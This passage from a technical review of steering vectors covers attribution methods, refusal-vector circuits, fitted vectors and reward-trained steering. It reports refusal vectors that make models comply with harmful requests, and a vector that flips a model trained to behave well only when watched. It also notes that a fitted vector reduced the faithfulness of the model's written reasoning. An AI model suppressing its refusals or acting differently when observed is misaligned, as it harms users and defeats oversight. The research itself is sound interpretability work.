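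Cancellation can also cause errors. Suppose a block raises F by 10 directly and lowers it by 9.5 through later layers, for a net effect of 0.5. Overestimating the second figure by 10% would reverse the sign of the total. Kramár and colleagues designed the variant AtP* (2024) to miss fewer important components. Even exact patching can miss redundant blocks, because removing just one of them may change nothing.

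Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, accounts for a changing slope by averaging it along the path from start to end. In the example, the slope is 0 for the first third of the path and 1 for the rest, so the average is 2/3. Multiplying this average by the change in x, which is 3, gives the correct answer of 2.

### Splitting the effect between features

A component matters to steering only if the vector changes it and the change affects the output. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) introduces steering attribution, which measures these two effects for each sparse autoencoder feature and multiplies them.

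The method starts with a complete cut, a set of internal quantities through which the whole effect of steering must pass. No quantity in the set may influence another, because the sum would then count some of the effect twice. The residual stream at one layer, across all token positions, meets both conditions. A sparse autoencoder splits this stream into feature activations A_i and a reconstruction error e. By the chain rule, the derivative of F with respect to the steering strength α is

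dF/dα = Σ_i (∂F/∂A_i) (dA_i/dα) + (∂F/∂h) · (de/dα)

where h is the residual stream and the sum covers every feature at every position. The last term also has to be summed over positions. In each product, dA_i/dα is the feature's response to steering and ∂F/∂A_i is the output's response to the feature.

Suppose F is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No", and there are only two features:

| | Response to steering | Output's response | Contribution to dF/dα |
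|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | −0.5 | −4 | 2 |
| Reconstruction error | | | −0.2 |
| Total | | | 2.8 |

Feature 2 contributes twice as much as feature 1 to the change in F. It favours "No", so steering raises F by weakening feature 2. Feature 1 would look 20 times as important as feature 2 if we compared only how strongly each responds to steering, and feature 2 would look 40 times as important as feature 1 if we compared only how strongly the output responds to each.

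The error term is needed because steering also changes the part of the stream that the autoencoder can't rebuild. If this term is large, the features leave much of the steering effect unexplained.

### Integrating over strength and drawing the graph

Both responses can change as the vector grows, so the researchers add up the products over the whole range of strengths and divide by the total change in F:

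importance of feature i = (1/ΔF) ∫ (∂F/∂A_i) (dA_i/dα) dα, from 0 to the full strength

Together with the error term, the importances in a complete cut sum to 1.

Suppose feature 2 starts with an activation of 2 and can't go below zero. Steering lowers it by 0.5 per unit of strength, so it reaches zero at strength 4 and has no further effect. By strength 6, feature 1 has contributed 6, feature 2 has contributed 8, and the error has contributed −1.2, for a total of 12.8. Their shares are 46.9%, 62.5% and −9.4%. Feature 2's share would be 71% if calculated from the slopes at strength 0, and zero if calculated from the slopes at strength 6.

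The method also draws a graph in which nodes are features and edges show how the effect passes from one feature to another. To weight an edge, the researchers multiply three rates: the earlier feature's response to steering, the later feature's response to the earlier one, and the output's response to the later one. Suppose an earlier feature rises by 3 per unit of strength, each unit of it lowers feature 2 by 0.1, and each unit of feature 2 lowers F by 4. This route contributes 3 × (−0.1) × (−4) = 1.2 to dF/dα, or 60% of feature 2's contribution. The researchers then integrate the product over strength and divide by ΔF, as they do for nodes.

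Forward-mode differentiation gives every feature's response to steering in one run, which takes about as much compute as two forward passes. A forward and a backward pass then give the output's response to every feature. If a backward pass counts the same as a forward pass, the total is equivalent to four forward passes per strength step, or 4K for K steps. Twenty steps would take the equivalent of 80 forward passes, however many features there are. Exact patching would require a separate run for each feature, and the autoencoders in this study have about 262,000 features per layer. Computing edges takes one more pass per source or target feature, so the researchers do this only for the most important nodes.

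### How Gemma detects an injected concept

The researchers applied the method to Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. They added steering vectors for 500 concepts, such as "bread", at layer 37 and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At strength 4, it reported one in about 39% of trials. It never reported one without an injection.

The vectors might simply push the model towards answering "Yes". To test this, the researchers took the difference between two concept vectors and steered with it in both directions. If a single direction controlled the answer, at most one of the two should trigger detection. For pairs of concepts that the model often detected on their own, both directions triggered detection in 23.3% of cases. A slope at strength zero can't explain this, since reversing the vector reverses the slope's sign.

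*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* instead proposes a two-stage circuit. In layers soon after the injection, hundreds of thousands of "evidence carrier" features respond to pushes in different directions. Some are specific, such as one for geological terms that responds to "granite", and others respond to general features of text, such as interjections. Together they suppress a much smaller group of later-layer "gate" features that promote the answer "No". When the gates are weak enough, the model can report an injected thought.

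The leading gate is feature 9959 at layer 45, which is normally active on words before an emphatic "no". Its activation is highest without steering and falls as the vector grows in either direction. The slope at or near that peak is a poor guide to what happens at full strength, so integration matters here.

In the attribution graph for "bread", this gate is one of the most important nodes. Both food-related and more general features feed into it through evidence carriers in the middle layers. Layer 45 also has high scores across concepts when the researchers sum over all the features of its feed-forward block. No single block carries all of the signal, because the residual stream also carries it around the block. Scores for different layers can overlap, so they shouldn't be added together.

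### Checks that use no gradients

The study also intervened directly on the proposed circuit:

| Intervention | Detection before | Detection after |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the layer-45 feed-forward output with its unsteered average | 39.0% | 24.2% |
| Return the top 200 gates to their unsteered values | 39.5% | 10.1% |
| Copy the gates' steered values into unsteered runs | 0% | up to 25.1% |
| Return 441,000 evidence carriers to their unsteered values | 38.6% | 13.8% |
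| Copy the carriers' steered values into unsteered runs | 0% | about 10.5% |

The first test is the most independent of steering attribution because it uses neither gradients nor sparse features. Layer 45 gave the largest drop of all the layers tested after the injection. The other tests use no gradients either, but they rely on the same learned features as the attribution graph, so they could share its errors if those features describe the model badly.

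The researchers chose the gates by how strongly each feature's output promotes "No" when passed straight to the unembedding. This measure ignores any effect through later layers, so steering attribution identified feature 9959 by a different method. The detection rates in the table are for 200 gates together, so they support the group's role better than the role of this one gate. When the researchers removed feature 9959's evidence carriers, its activation roughly doubled in all six concepts they examined. This supports the interpretation, shown in the graph, that the carriers suppress it.

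The researchers used the same direct score to select the 200 features that push hardest towards "Yes". Returning these features to their unsteered values made no meaningful difference to detection. A strong effect on the output is therefore not enough to identify the features that carry a steering effect.

The results for attention agree less well. Steering attribution gave high scores to attention at layers 39 and 61, but replacing the output of whole attention layers hardly changed detection. Other components may compensate for the replaced output, or the scores may reflect shifts in the logits that are too small to change the answer.

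Gemma seems to acquire the circuit after pretraining. The base model claims to detect an injected thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not one was injected, and no single layer stands out in its ablation results. The circuit has more to do with noticing an injection than with naming the concept. When the researchers started the model's answer with a claim that it had detected an injected thought and left it to name the concept, restoring the gates lowered its accuracy only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

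### How refusal vectors work

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced the effect of refusal vectors in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. Adding such a vector makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model comply with harmful ones. They scored the connections between blocks as well as the blocks themselves, and extended attribution patching from one predicted token to whole responses:

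1. Generate responses with and without steering, and keep the prompts for which steering changes refusal to compliance or the reverse.
2. Feed the steered response, as fixed text, to the model with and without steering.
3. At each position, find the most likely next token in each run. If the two tokens differ, use the difference between their logits as the target. If they agree, skip the position.
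4. Score each connection by multiplying the change in the earlier block's output by the gradient at the later block's input, averaged over ten steering strengths.
5. Average the scores over positions and responses.

They repeated the procedure on the unsteered responses, with the roles of the two runs reversed.

The averaging in step 4 is a form of integrated gradients. It differs from steering attribution, which multiplies the two responses at each strength before adding up the products. If a block changes only at low strengths and the output responds to it only at high strengths, steering attribution gives the block a score of zero, but multiplying the block's total change by the average gradient gives a nonzero score. The two methods agree at the steered layer, because the stream changes there at a constant rate.

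To test the scores, Cheng and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring connections in the steered model and set all others to their unsteered values. Keeping between 8% and 11% of the connections recovered 85% of the steering effect on the logit differences. The remaining connections alone recovered almost none of it. This test is a direct intervention, but the researchers found and evaluated the circuits on prompts from the same two test sets.

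#### Vectors made by different methods

On Gemma and Llama, the researchers compared a contrastive vector with two fitted vectors. One was fitted to maximise the probability of responses with the desired behaviour, and the other was fitted to also lower the probability of responses without it. The cosine similarities between the three vectors were 0.10 to 0.42, but when two of their circuits were compared, about 90% or more of the smaller circuit's connections also appeared in the larger one. A circuit found with one vector recovered most of the effect of the others, while random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10%.

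Vectors that point in quite different directions can therefore act through largely the same parts of a model. But the three vectors were not fully independent, because all acted at the same layer and the compliant responses used to fit two of them came from a model steered with the contrastive vector. Vectors trained on unrelated responses or applied at different layers would provide a stronger test.

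#### What the vectors do to attention

An attention head compares queries with keys to decide how much weight to give each earlier position, then uses those weights to combine the values, which carry information from those positions. Very few of the highest-scoring connections led to queries or keys. This would be weak evidence on its own, because gradients can miss large changes in attention weights.

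The researchers therefore also tested attention without gradients. At each new token, they ran the model unsteered, saved all its attention weights, and used them in a steered run. They then did the same for the values. In two further tests, they steered the model but subtracted the vector from the inputs to either the values or the feed-forward blocks.

| What the researchers removed | Average loss of steering effect |
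|---|---|
| Effect on attention weights | 8.8 percentage points |
| Effect on attention values | 64.0 points |
| Direct effect on attention values only | 47.0 points |
| Direct effect on feed-forward blocks only | 45.2 points |

The losses are averages over the three models and over tests of both added and subtracted vectors. The effect of freezing the attention weights was not always small. In Llama, it reduced the share of harmful requests that got past refusal from 85% to 70%. Steering can also still affect the attention weights indirectly in this test, because the weights in the unsteered run depend on the text that the steered model has already written.

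Part of the explanation is that the researchers added the same vector at every position. Ignoring normalisation, suppose a head gives position j a weight a_j, and a matrix W turns the activation there into the head's output. With steering, the output is

Σ_j a_j (h_j + αv) W = Σ_j a_j h_j W + αvW

because the weights sum to 1. The vector's direct contribution, αvW, is the same wherever the head looks. The weights still matter to the first term, but for refusal the changes there seem to have little effect. If a researcher steers only one position, the contribution does depend on how much weight that position gets, so the result may not carry over.

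The term vW can also be easier to interpret than v. For one fitted vector in Gemma, the logit lens gave unrelated word fragments. After the vector passed through one attention head, the top 20 tokens included "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety".

#### Which coordinates matter

Cheng and colleagues also used the average gradient at the steered layer to find the important coordinates of the steering vectors, and set the coordinates with small gradients to zero. On Gemma, the full contrastive vector got past refusal on 80% of harmful requests in one benchmark, compared with 77% when 84% of its coordinates were set to zero. Zeroing the same number of coordinates at random lowered the rate to 12%, and zeroing those with the smallest values lowered it to 61%.

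In Llama, a version of the vector with only 9 of its 3,072 coordinates suppressed refusal almost as well as the full vector but rarely caused refusal of harmless requests. In another benchmark, the nine-coordinate version got past refusal on 83% of harmful requests, compared with 87% for the full vector. When added to make the model refuse harmless requests, it failed on 95.5% of them, compared with 3% for the full vector.

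### Learning which locations to scale

Another way to locate important components is to learn how much to strengthen or weaken each one. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, gave each chosen layer and token position a single learned number a, and replaced the activation h there with

h(1 + βa)

where β controls the strength and sign of the whole intervention. This can strengthen, weaken or reverse an activation but can't turn it in a new direction. The derivative of F with respect to a is β times the dot product of h and its gradient, so at the start of training it resembles an attribution-patching score for switching the activation off.

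They used gradient descent to fit these numbers so that setting β to 1 would make the model prefer the correct answer to a wrong one, setting it to −1 would reverse the preference, and the probabilities of other tokens would change as little as possible. A penalty on the absolute size of the numbers pushes most of them towards zero, so those that remain correspond to a few locations.

Activation scaling uses one number per layer and token position, which comes to 912 numbers for a 19-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1,600 coordinates per activation. A separate steering vector at each location would take 1,459,200. The two methods were compared on two artificial tasks, choosing between a true capital city and a false one given in the prompt, and working out which of two people was receiving something. Activation scaling controlled the answers on new prompts about as well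 as steering vectors did, and it usually needed far fewer nonzero parameters.

The learned scales highlighted the positions of the competing names and the layers where changing them mattered most. When Stoehr and colleagues fitted the steering vectors several times, the vectors pointed in different directions, but the sizes of their changes across locations were more consistent. The place to intervene may therefore be better determined than the direction. But they warn that a successful intervention at one location doesn't rule out equally good ones elsewhere. The basic method works only for prompts of a fixed length, so they developed a version that computes each scale from the activation itself.

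### Tracing outputs to training data

The methods above trace an effect through the model, whereas *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) uses steering to study which training examples influenced an output. Retraining the model without certain examples and comparing the results would measure this influence directly, but doing so for every example in a large dataset would take too much compute.

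STRIDE instead divides the training data into 1,000 overlapping subsets, with each example in ten of them, and learns a steering operator for each subset. The change an operator makes depends on the current activation, whereas a steering vector is fixed. The operators share one small network, but each also has its own parameters. STRIDE trains them to improve the model's predictions on their subsets' texts, to leave its predictions on other texts unchanged, and to make each subset's effect roughly equal to the sum of its examples' effects.

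This procedure computes gradients only of the training loss, with respect to the shared network's weights and the subsets' own parameters. The language model stays frozen, and STRIDE doesn't differentiate the model's output with respect to its weights or any training example. In the main description, the operators change the logits directly, but according to the implementation details, they change the residual stream at an intermediate layer. In that case, the gradients must pass back through the frozen layers above.

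STRIDE analyses a new text without using gradients of the language model. It applies each operator in turn and records how much the loss on the text falls. It then looks for a small set of training examples whose individual influences add up to these changes. Suppose the subsets {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, D} reduce the loss by 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The simplest explanation is that example A has an influence of 0.5 and the others have none.

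Dagli and colleagues use retrained models only to test the results, not to fit the operators, although they describe the operators as fitted to the effects of retraining. For four language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, they compared predicted changes in loss with the actual changes after training on 256 random subsets. STRIDE's average correlations were 0.158 to 0.179, higher than those of any rival method. The next best, AirRep, reached 0.141 to 0.159 on the three smaller models and would have taken an estimated 116 hours on the largest, compared with 9.9 for STRIDE. On four fine-tuning datasets, STRIDE did better than AirRep on two and worse on two.

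Correlations below 0.2 are low, even if randomness in retraining accounts for some of the mismatch. STRIDE may help select promising examples from a large dataset, but its score for one example is weak evidence that the example caused a particular output.

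## Fitting a vector to a chosen behaviour

Researchers compute a contrastive vector from activations alone, without checking how it changes the output. To fit a vector by gradient descent, they write the desired behaviour as a loss, a number that falls as the output gets closer to that behaviour, and use the gradient to adjust the vector until the loss is low. Fitted vectors often steer much better than contrastive ones. But fitting only requires that the vector lower the loss, so its success can come from an ability the model already had or from something that training added to the vector.

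### The training loop

Most studies use some version of this procedure:

1. Freeze the model's weights, choose a layer, and set v to zero or to small random numbers.
2. Run the model with v added on a batch of examples, and compute the loss L.
3. Run the backward pass to get the gradient of L with respect to v.
4. Take a small step against the gradient: v ← v − η ∇_v L, where η is the learning rate.
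5. If v has grown too long, shorten it.
6. Repeat until the loss stops falling on examples kept out of training.

Fitting steering vectors means training very few parameters. Cai and colleagues fit one vector at each of 16 layers of Qwen3-4B, for a total of 40,960 parameters, or about one for every 100,000 weights in the model. In one of their set-ups, the learning rate for the vectors is 0.1, compared with 0.00001 for training all the weights.

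Many losses keep falling as the steering vector v gets longer. Suppose the desired answer starts at even odds and each unit of v's length s raises its log-odds by 1. The loss is then log(1 + e^−s), which is 0.31 at length 1, 0.007 at length 5 and 0.00005 at length 10. It never reaches zero, so training keeps lengthening v for almost no benefit while v's other effects on the model grow too. To prevent this, researchers can cap the length, add a penalty to the loss, or stop early. Wu and colleagues draw the steering strength at random from a fixed set during training, so that one direction has to work at several strengths. They found this made training much more stable.

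No formula gives the best layer, so researchers try several. For each combination of vector type and loss, Wu and colleagues made 72 training runs on their smaller models and 168 on their larger ones to choose the layer, learning rate and other settings. The best of that many runs will look good partly by luck, so they chose the settings on a small separate set of examples.

### Reproducing a given text

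The simplest objective is the likelihood of a fixed text. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, fitted one vector per sentence to maximise

Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1}, v)

where x_t is the sentence's token at position t. They used the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 768 numbers per activation, and took sentences from film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia. Then they gave the model only a start token and the vector, let it choose the most probable token at each step, and compared the result with the original using BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences on which 100 is a perfect match.

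| Where they added the vector | At every position | At the first position only |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 33.99 | |
| Layer 6, after attention | 100.0 | 99.80 |
| Layer 7, after the feed-forward block | 100.0 | 99.25 |
| Just before the unembedding | 6.72 | |

The failure in the last row is expected, because a constant vector added just before the unembedding shifts a given token's logit by the same amount at every position. This can make some words more frequent but can't put them in order. In the middle of the model, a vector works even when added only at the first position, although later positions can only access it through attention.

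A sentence of 128 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 takes at most 2,000 bits to specify, or 2.6 bits for each of the vector's 768 coordinates. The vector therefore has room to store the whole sentence. Subramani and colleagues argue that their vectors do more than store the text and also rely on information already in the model, and some of their results fit this view. They fitted eight vectors to the same sentence from different random starts, and the average of the eight still reproduced it almost perfectly, with a BLEU of 99.4 across sentences. They also subtracted the average vector of 100 negative restaurant reviews from that of 100 positive ones. Adding 1.5 times this difference to the vector for "the desserts were very bland" changed the output to "the desserts were very tasty". The opposite change produced less fluent text, and at the same strength one positive review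 became "bitter" repeated over and over.

Whatever the vectors store, the experiment shows that a fitted vector can make a model write a particular text it had no special tendency to write. A vector that produces its target output is therefore weak evidence about the model unless it also works on examples outside its training set.

### Learning from one example

In 2025, Jacob Dunefsky and Arman Cohan tested how far a vector fitted to a single training example generalises. One of their subjects was a model that other researchers had trained to behave well only when it appeared to be watched. Adding a vector fitted to one example made this model behave harmfully on prompts where it normally behaved well, and subtracting the vector suppressed harmful behaviour on prompts where the model normally misbehaved. Because both effects occurred on new prompts, the vector probably corresponds to something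 the model uses to choose between the two kinds of behaviour. Vectors fitted to suppress a refusal of one request also often suppress refusals of other requests.

They also studied how a chat model recovers after it has stated fiction as fact. Such a model may go on to admit that the information was false. Their fitted vectors indicated that the ability to recover doesn't depend on the model explicitly making this admission.

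Vectors fitted to one example can also produce the wrong behaviour. In *Activation Flow*, vectors fitted to a single question made the model repeat that question's answer letter. If the correct answer is B, the example fits both "answer correctly" and "answer B". Adding examples with different answer letters rules out repeating one letter, but other unintended solutions may remain. A vector may also change behaviour that its loss doesn't measure. Dunefsky and Cohan fitted vectors to make a model write insecure code, and the model also gave harmful answers to open-ended questions unrelated to code.

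### Preferring one answer to another

A likelihood objective only says which answer should become more probable. A preference objective also names an answer that should lose. Cao and colleagues introduced one for steering vectors in 2024, called bi-directional preference optimisation, or BiPO. Let y_c be a response that contains the desired concept, y an ordinary response to the same prompt, p the unsteered model's probability and p_v the steered model's. As Wu and colleagues restate it, BiPO computes

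Δ = log[p_v(y_c) / p(y_c)] − log[p_v(y) / p(y)]

loss = −log σ(αβΔ)

where σ is the logistic function, β is 0.1, and α is the steering strength, drawn between −1 and 1. When α is negative the two responses swap roles, so the same vector has to promote the concept in one direction and suppress it in the other.

BiPO measures improvement over the unsteered model. Suppose the log-probabilities of y_c and the ordinary response y are −60 and −40 without steering, and −50 and −42 with a vector applied at strength 1. Then Δ = 10 + 2 = 12. Under the steered model, y is still e⁸, or about 3,000, times as probable as y_c, but with β = 0.1 the weight of this example in the gradient, βσ(−βΔ), has already fallen from 0.05 to 0.023.

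Wu and colleagues designed their own objective, RePS, for concepts that the unsteered model would almost never mention, such as the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. For positive steering it uses

Δ⁺ = (β⁺ / |y_c|) log p_v(y_c) − (1 / |y|) log p_v(y)

β⁺ = max(log p(y) − log p(y_c), 1)

where |y| is the number of tokens in y. The unsteered model now affects only the weight β⁺, which grows when it considers the desired response unlikely. If both responses in the example have 20 tokens, β⁺ is 20 and Δ⁺ is −50 + 2.1 = −47.9. The loss, −log σ(Δ⁺), is then also 47.9, and it keeps pulling at nearly full strength until the log-probability of y_c approaches −2.

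For suppression, RePS removes the activation's component along v if that component is positive, instead of subtracting the vector. It then trains the model to prefer the ordinary response in this state. The total loss is the sum of the two parts.

#### Results on AxBench

The comparison uses AxBench, a benchmark for steering models towards named concepts, with 72 pairs of training responses per concept. After training, another language model gives each steered response to a new instruction three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a response that mentions the concept but ignores the instruction scores zero. Wu and colleagues used five instructions per concept to choose the steering strength and five others to measure the score.

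| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| Vector, likelihood | 0.663 | 0.788 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Vector, BiPO | 0.199 | 0.217 | | |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.798 | 0.631 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| Contrastive vector | 0.297 | 0.322 | | |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.177 | 0.191 | | |

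LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, adds small trainable matrices to the frozen weights. It did best on the smallest model and scored below the fitted vectors on the others, though Wu and colleagues say that a longer search for good settings might improve it. Prompting beat every other method on models with 9 billion parameters or more. The RePS vector beat prompting only in the first column, and at layer 20 of the same model it scored 0.606 to prompting's 0.731.

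Fitting the vector seems to matter more than the choice between RePS and plain likelihood, which differ by only 0.011 and 0.041 on the two largest models. The size of the advantage over contrastive vectors is less certain, because the contrastive scores come from the original AxBench paper, which tuned its methods differently. Autoencoder features score low even though AxBench took its concepts from descriptions of such features. A feature can respond to a concept in text without being good at producing it, and some of the automatic descriptions may be wrong.

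Prompting was also the best way to suppress a concept under ordinary conditions, but the RePS vector did better when users told the model to ignore its instructions. With 20 rules such as those in a system prompt, the vector scored 0.870 on Gemma-3-12B, while a system prompt scored 0.427 when placed before the user's message and 0.171 when placed after it. Telling the model to ignore its instructions doesn't remove a vector that the operator adds to the activations.

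### Training on reward

Likelihood and preference objectives both need example responses. For mathematics it is easier to let the model write its own answers and check them. If r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to problem x, and π_v is the steered model, the score-function formula for the gradient of the expected reward J becomes

∇_v J = E[ (r(x, y) − b(x)) ∇_v log π_v(y | x) ]

where b(x) is the average reward of several sampled answers to the same problem. The researcher moves v along this gradient, since reward should rise. If 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, each correct answer gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Problems on which all the answers are right, or all are wrong, contribute nothing.

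Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, trained a vector at every layer this way on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH. They compared the vectors with reinforcement learning on all the weights, using four models and testing each on both sets. Full training scored higher in ten of the 16 comparisons, the vectors scored higher in five, and one was a tie. The vectors were never more than 7 points behind.

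Qwen-2.5-1.5B went from 0.63% to 73.84% on GSM8K, but the reward required the answer to appear in a box. The model probably scored near zero at first because it seldom used the box, and a vector could raise the score a lot by getting the model to use it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a better test because it started at 66.03%. Both the vectors and full training raised it to 87.22%.

Sinii and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens reasoning skills the model already has. They acknowledge assuming that a steering vector can amplify existing features but can't create new ones. The sentence vectors for GPT-2 show that a vector can also carry new content, but this objection is weaker here because a few vectors can't store the answers to hundreds of unseen problems. The frozen weights must do the calculation. It is still unclear how much of the gain comes from better reasoning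 and how much from a better format or a more careful style.

#### A vector that writes "To"

In a follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a vector at one layer at a time, using 2,048 sampled answers for each gradient step. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last layer's vector alone closed more than half the gap between the base model and full training. No later layers process this vector, so it can only shift the logits. It mostly raised the probability of "To" as the first word of the answer.

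The researchers then removed the vector and added "To" to the end of each prompt. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. An answer that begins with "To" probably leads into a worked solution more often than one that begins with a number. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the favoured word was "Step", and the vector's gain was much smaller. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, adding "Step" to the prompt raised accuracy more than the vector did, perhaps because the vector keeps disturbing later words.

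Some vectors at earlier layers did more than favour an opening word. In Qwen, the vector at the second-to-last layer did better, and it also favoured Python comment markers and words about process, such as "calculations" in place of "solution". No single-layer vector matched vectors at all layers when the model sampled its answers at random, but several did with greedy decoding. Training vectors at every layer may therefore help partly by making the model's choices less random.

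The vectors also partly transferred between related models. Vectors trained at all layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave its instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors. Transfer in the other direction gave 38%, and vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse.

#### Copying a model trained on reward

Cai and colleagues fit their vectors to imitate a reward-trained copy of the original model, not to earn reward directly. In one version the steered model writes the text, and the loss is

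E[ Σ_t ( log π_v(y_t | earlier tokens) − log π*(y_t | earlier tokens) ) ]

where π* is the trained model. This is the KL divergence between the two, and it gives feedback on every token rather than one reward per answer. With one vector at each steered layer, the original model recovered more than 85% of the gain on most tasks in mathematics, science, coding and instruction following.

The vectors did much worse at imitating models that had not learned through reinforcement learning, and some runs collapsed. So a few vectors can't reproduce every change to a model. Reinforcement learning appears to make a change that is unusually easy to express as a constant shift in activations, at least when it starts from the same model that the vectors steer.

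*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports a similar contrast for image generators, comparing vectors with a LoRA of the same size. The LoRA recovered detectably more of the gain from supervised fine-tuning than the vectors did, but not of the gain from reinforcement learning. Vectors trained directly on reward scored higher than the models trained on the same rewards. People who compared the images preferred the vectors' images 50% to 52% of the time, so the higher scores didn't mean visibly better pictures.

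### Eliciting an ability the model rarely uses

In experiments on injected thoughts, Gemma 3 27B often failed to detect the concept vectors that researchers added to its activations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tests whether adding a second, fitted vector can make the model detect them. This vector was trained on 400 concepts, with ten injected and ten ordinary trials for each. The target response was one sentence, either "Yes, I detect an injected thought" with the name of the concept on injected trials or a plain denial on ordinary trials. Both kinds of trial used the same fitted vector.

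At layer 29, the vector raised detection by 74.7 percentage points on 100 new concepts. The share of trials in which the model both detected the injection and named the concept rose by 54.7 points, and there were still no false alarms.

According to the logit lens, the vector pushes the model towards "yes". This can improve accuracy if the model already has evidence of an injection but its threshold for saying "yes" is too high. Suppose injections produce between 3 and 8 units of internal evidence, ordinary prompts produce none, and the model says "yes" only above 6. Lowering the threshold to 2 would catch every injection without a false alarm. This explanation fits the circuit that steering attribution had traced, in which gate features make "No" the model's default answer. With the fitted vector in place, the main gate was less active and features in the last few layers accounted for more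 of the effect.

The benefit was narrow, and the vector did harm elsewhere:

| Measure | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions a hint that changed its answer, MMLU | 37.5% | 21.5% |
| Mentions a hint that changed its answer, GPQA | 44.6% | 19.4% |
| Recognises text that someone else put in its mouth | 36.3% | 16.1% |
| Complies fully with jailbreak prompts | 40.2% | 42.6% |

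The first two rows show the faithfulness of the model's written reasoning on two sets of exam questions. The researchers added a hint to the question and, when it changed the answer, checked whether the model acknowledged it. Responses also became about half as long, which leaves less room to mention the hint. The researchers blame the short, confident target sentences, and the vector may well have learned their style along with the task. Training on longer targets would test this. Testing detection on new concepts did not reveal the problem, because the held-out trials used the same question and called for the same kind of answer as in training.

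### Satisfying another model

An activation oracle is a language model that has learned to answer questions about another model's activations in plain words. In *Dreaming Vectors*, an informal project from 2026, the author used an oracle's answer as the objective. The oracle was a fine-tuned copy of Gemma 2 9B. Given a vector, it had to answer a question such as which group of animals the model was thinking about, and the loss was

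max(0, −log p(target) − 0.01) + 5(‖v‖ − 1)²

where p(target) is the oracle's probability for the chosen word, here "Bird". The first term disappears once the oracle is about 99% sure, and the second keeps the vector's length near 1. The gradient runs only through the oracle, so training never checks what the vector does to Gemma itself.

The author then multiplied the vector by 300 and added it to the ordinary Gemma at layer 21. When asked for five animals, the unsteered model named an elephant, a giraffe, a dolphin, a tiger and a penguin. With the vector, it named five birds. Vectors for other concepts were less reliable, and the author guesses that about 40% of the examples showed the intended effect. The vector for a male user worked only when subtracted. Another attempt at the same concept made the model list men's clothes in Dutch, since the loss did not require it to stay in English.

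In a second experiment, the author sought a vector that would make the oracle detect the concept without otherwise affecting Gemma. The author added the average squared change in Gemma's final-layer activations on neutral prompts to the loss, and took the gradient through Gemma as well as the oracle. For "Bird", the change fell from 52 to 1.5 and the oracle's confidence did not fall. The steered model now listed a dog, a cat, an elephant, a giraffe and a lion. Even at a strength of 1,000, it produced only repetitive text that didn't mention birds. The result held in three attempts, but the author found no other concept for which the method worked as reliably.

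The oracle receives the vector near its first layer, in place of a special token, whereas the steered model receives it at layer 21. A vector can therefore affect one model's output without affecting the other's. This shows that the oracle can't be trusted on every input, but not how often it is wrong about activations from real text, which haven't been optimised to produce mistakes.

### Many vectors for one behaviour

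The vectors that did steer in *Dreaming Vectors* mostly had a cosine similarity below 0.05 with contrastive vectors for the same concept. Cai and colleagues examined this more systematically by fitting a set of vectors to a science task, then a second set perpendicular to the first at every layer, then a third perpendicular to both, and so on. Used alone, the first set reached 67.5% accuracy and the eighth 62.0%. Two sets of vectors can therefore be perpendicular at every layer and still perform similarly. There may be fewer such alternatives when steering at a single layer. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii and colleagues fitted perpendicular replacements at layers 14 and 15, and neither matched the original.

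Several perpendicular solutions might mean that the model has several independent routes to the behaviour, but the optimiser can also produce them. Suppose the target rises with slope 1 along the first coordinate and 0.1 along the second. The steepest direction is (1, 0.1), and a vector perpendicular to it would have no first-order effect. Adam, the optimiser in several of these studies, rescales each coordinate so that its first step is about the same size in all of them, so it would move along (1, 1). The slope along the perpendicular direction (1, −1) is still 82% of the slope along (1, 1), though the model responds to only one direction. Comparing each fitted vector with the gradient at zero would help separate the two explanations.

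The fitted directions aren't arbitrary, however. Cai and colleagues found that vectors for the same task pointed in similar directions even when fitted to imitate different trained models, as long as first vectors were compared with first vectors, second with second, and so on. They also fitted vectors to physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. The more closely two subjects' vectors aligned, the more of the gain carried over from one subject to the other. Alignment accounted for 91% of the variation in how much carried over, but this was measured on only six pairs of subjects, all with the same base model.

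## Searching for behaviours without naming them first

A vector trained for a stated behaviour doesn't help an auditor find behaviours that nobody has thought of. In 2024, Andrew Mack and Alex Turner proposed MELBO ("mechanistically eliciting latent behaviours"), a method whose objective doesn't specify a behaviour. It searches for the vector that changes a later layer's activations the most. A person then reads the steered model's output and decides whether it is interesting.

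### Maximising the change in a later layer

MELBO adds a vector v at an early layer, the source, and measures how far the activations move at a later layer, the target. In its simplest form, it looks for the v that maximises

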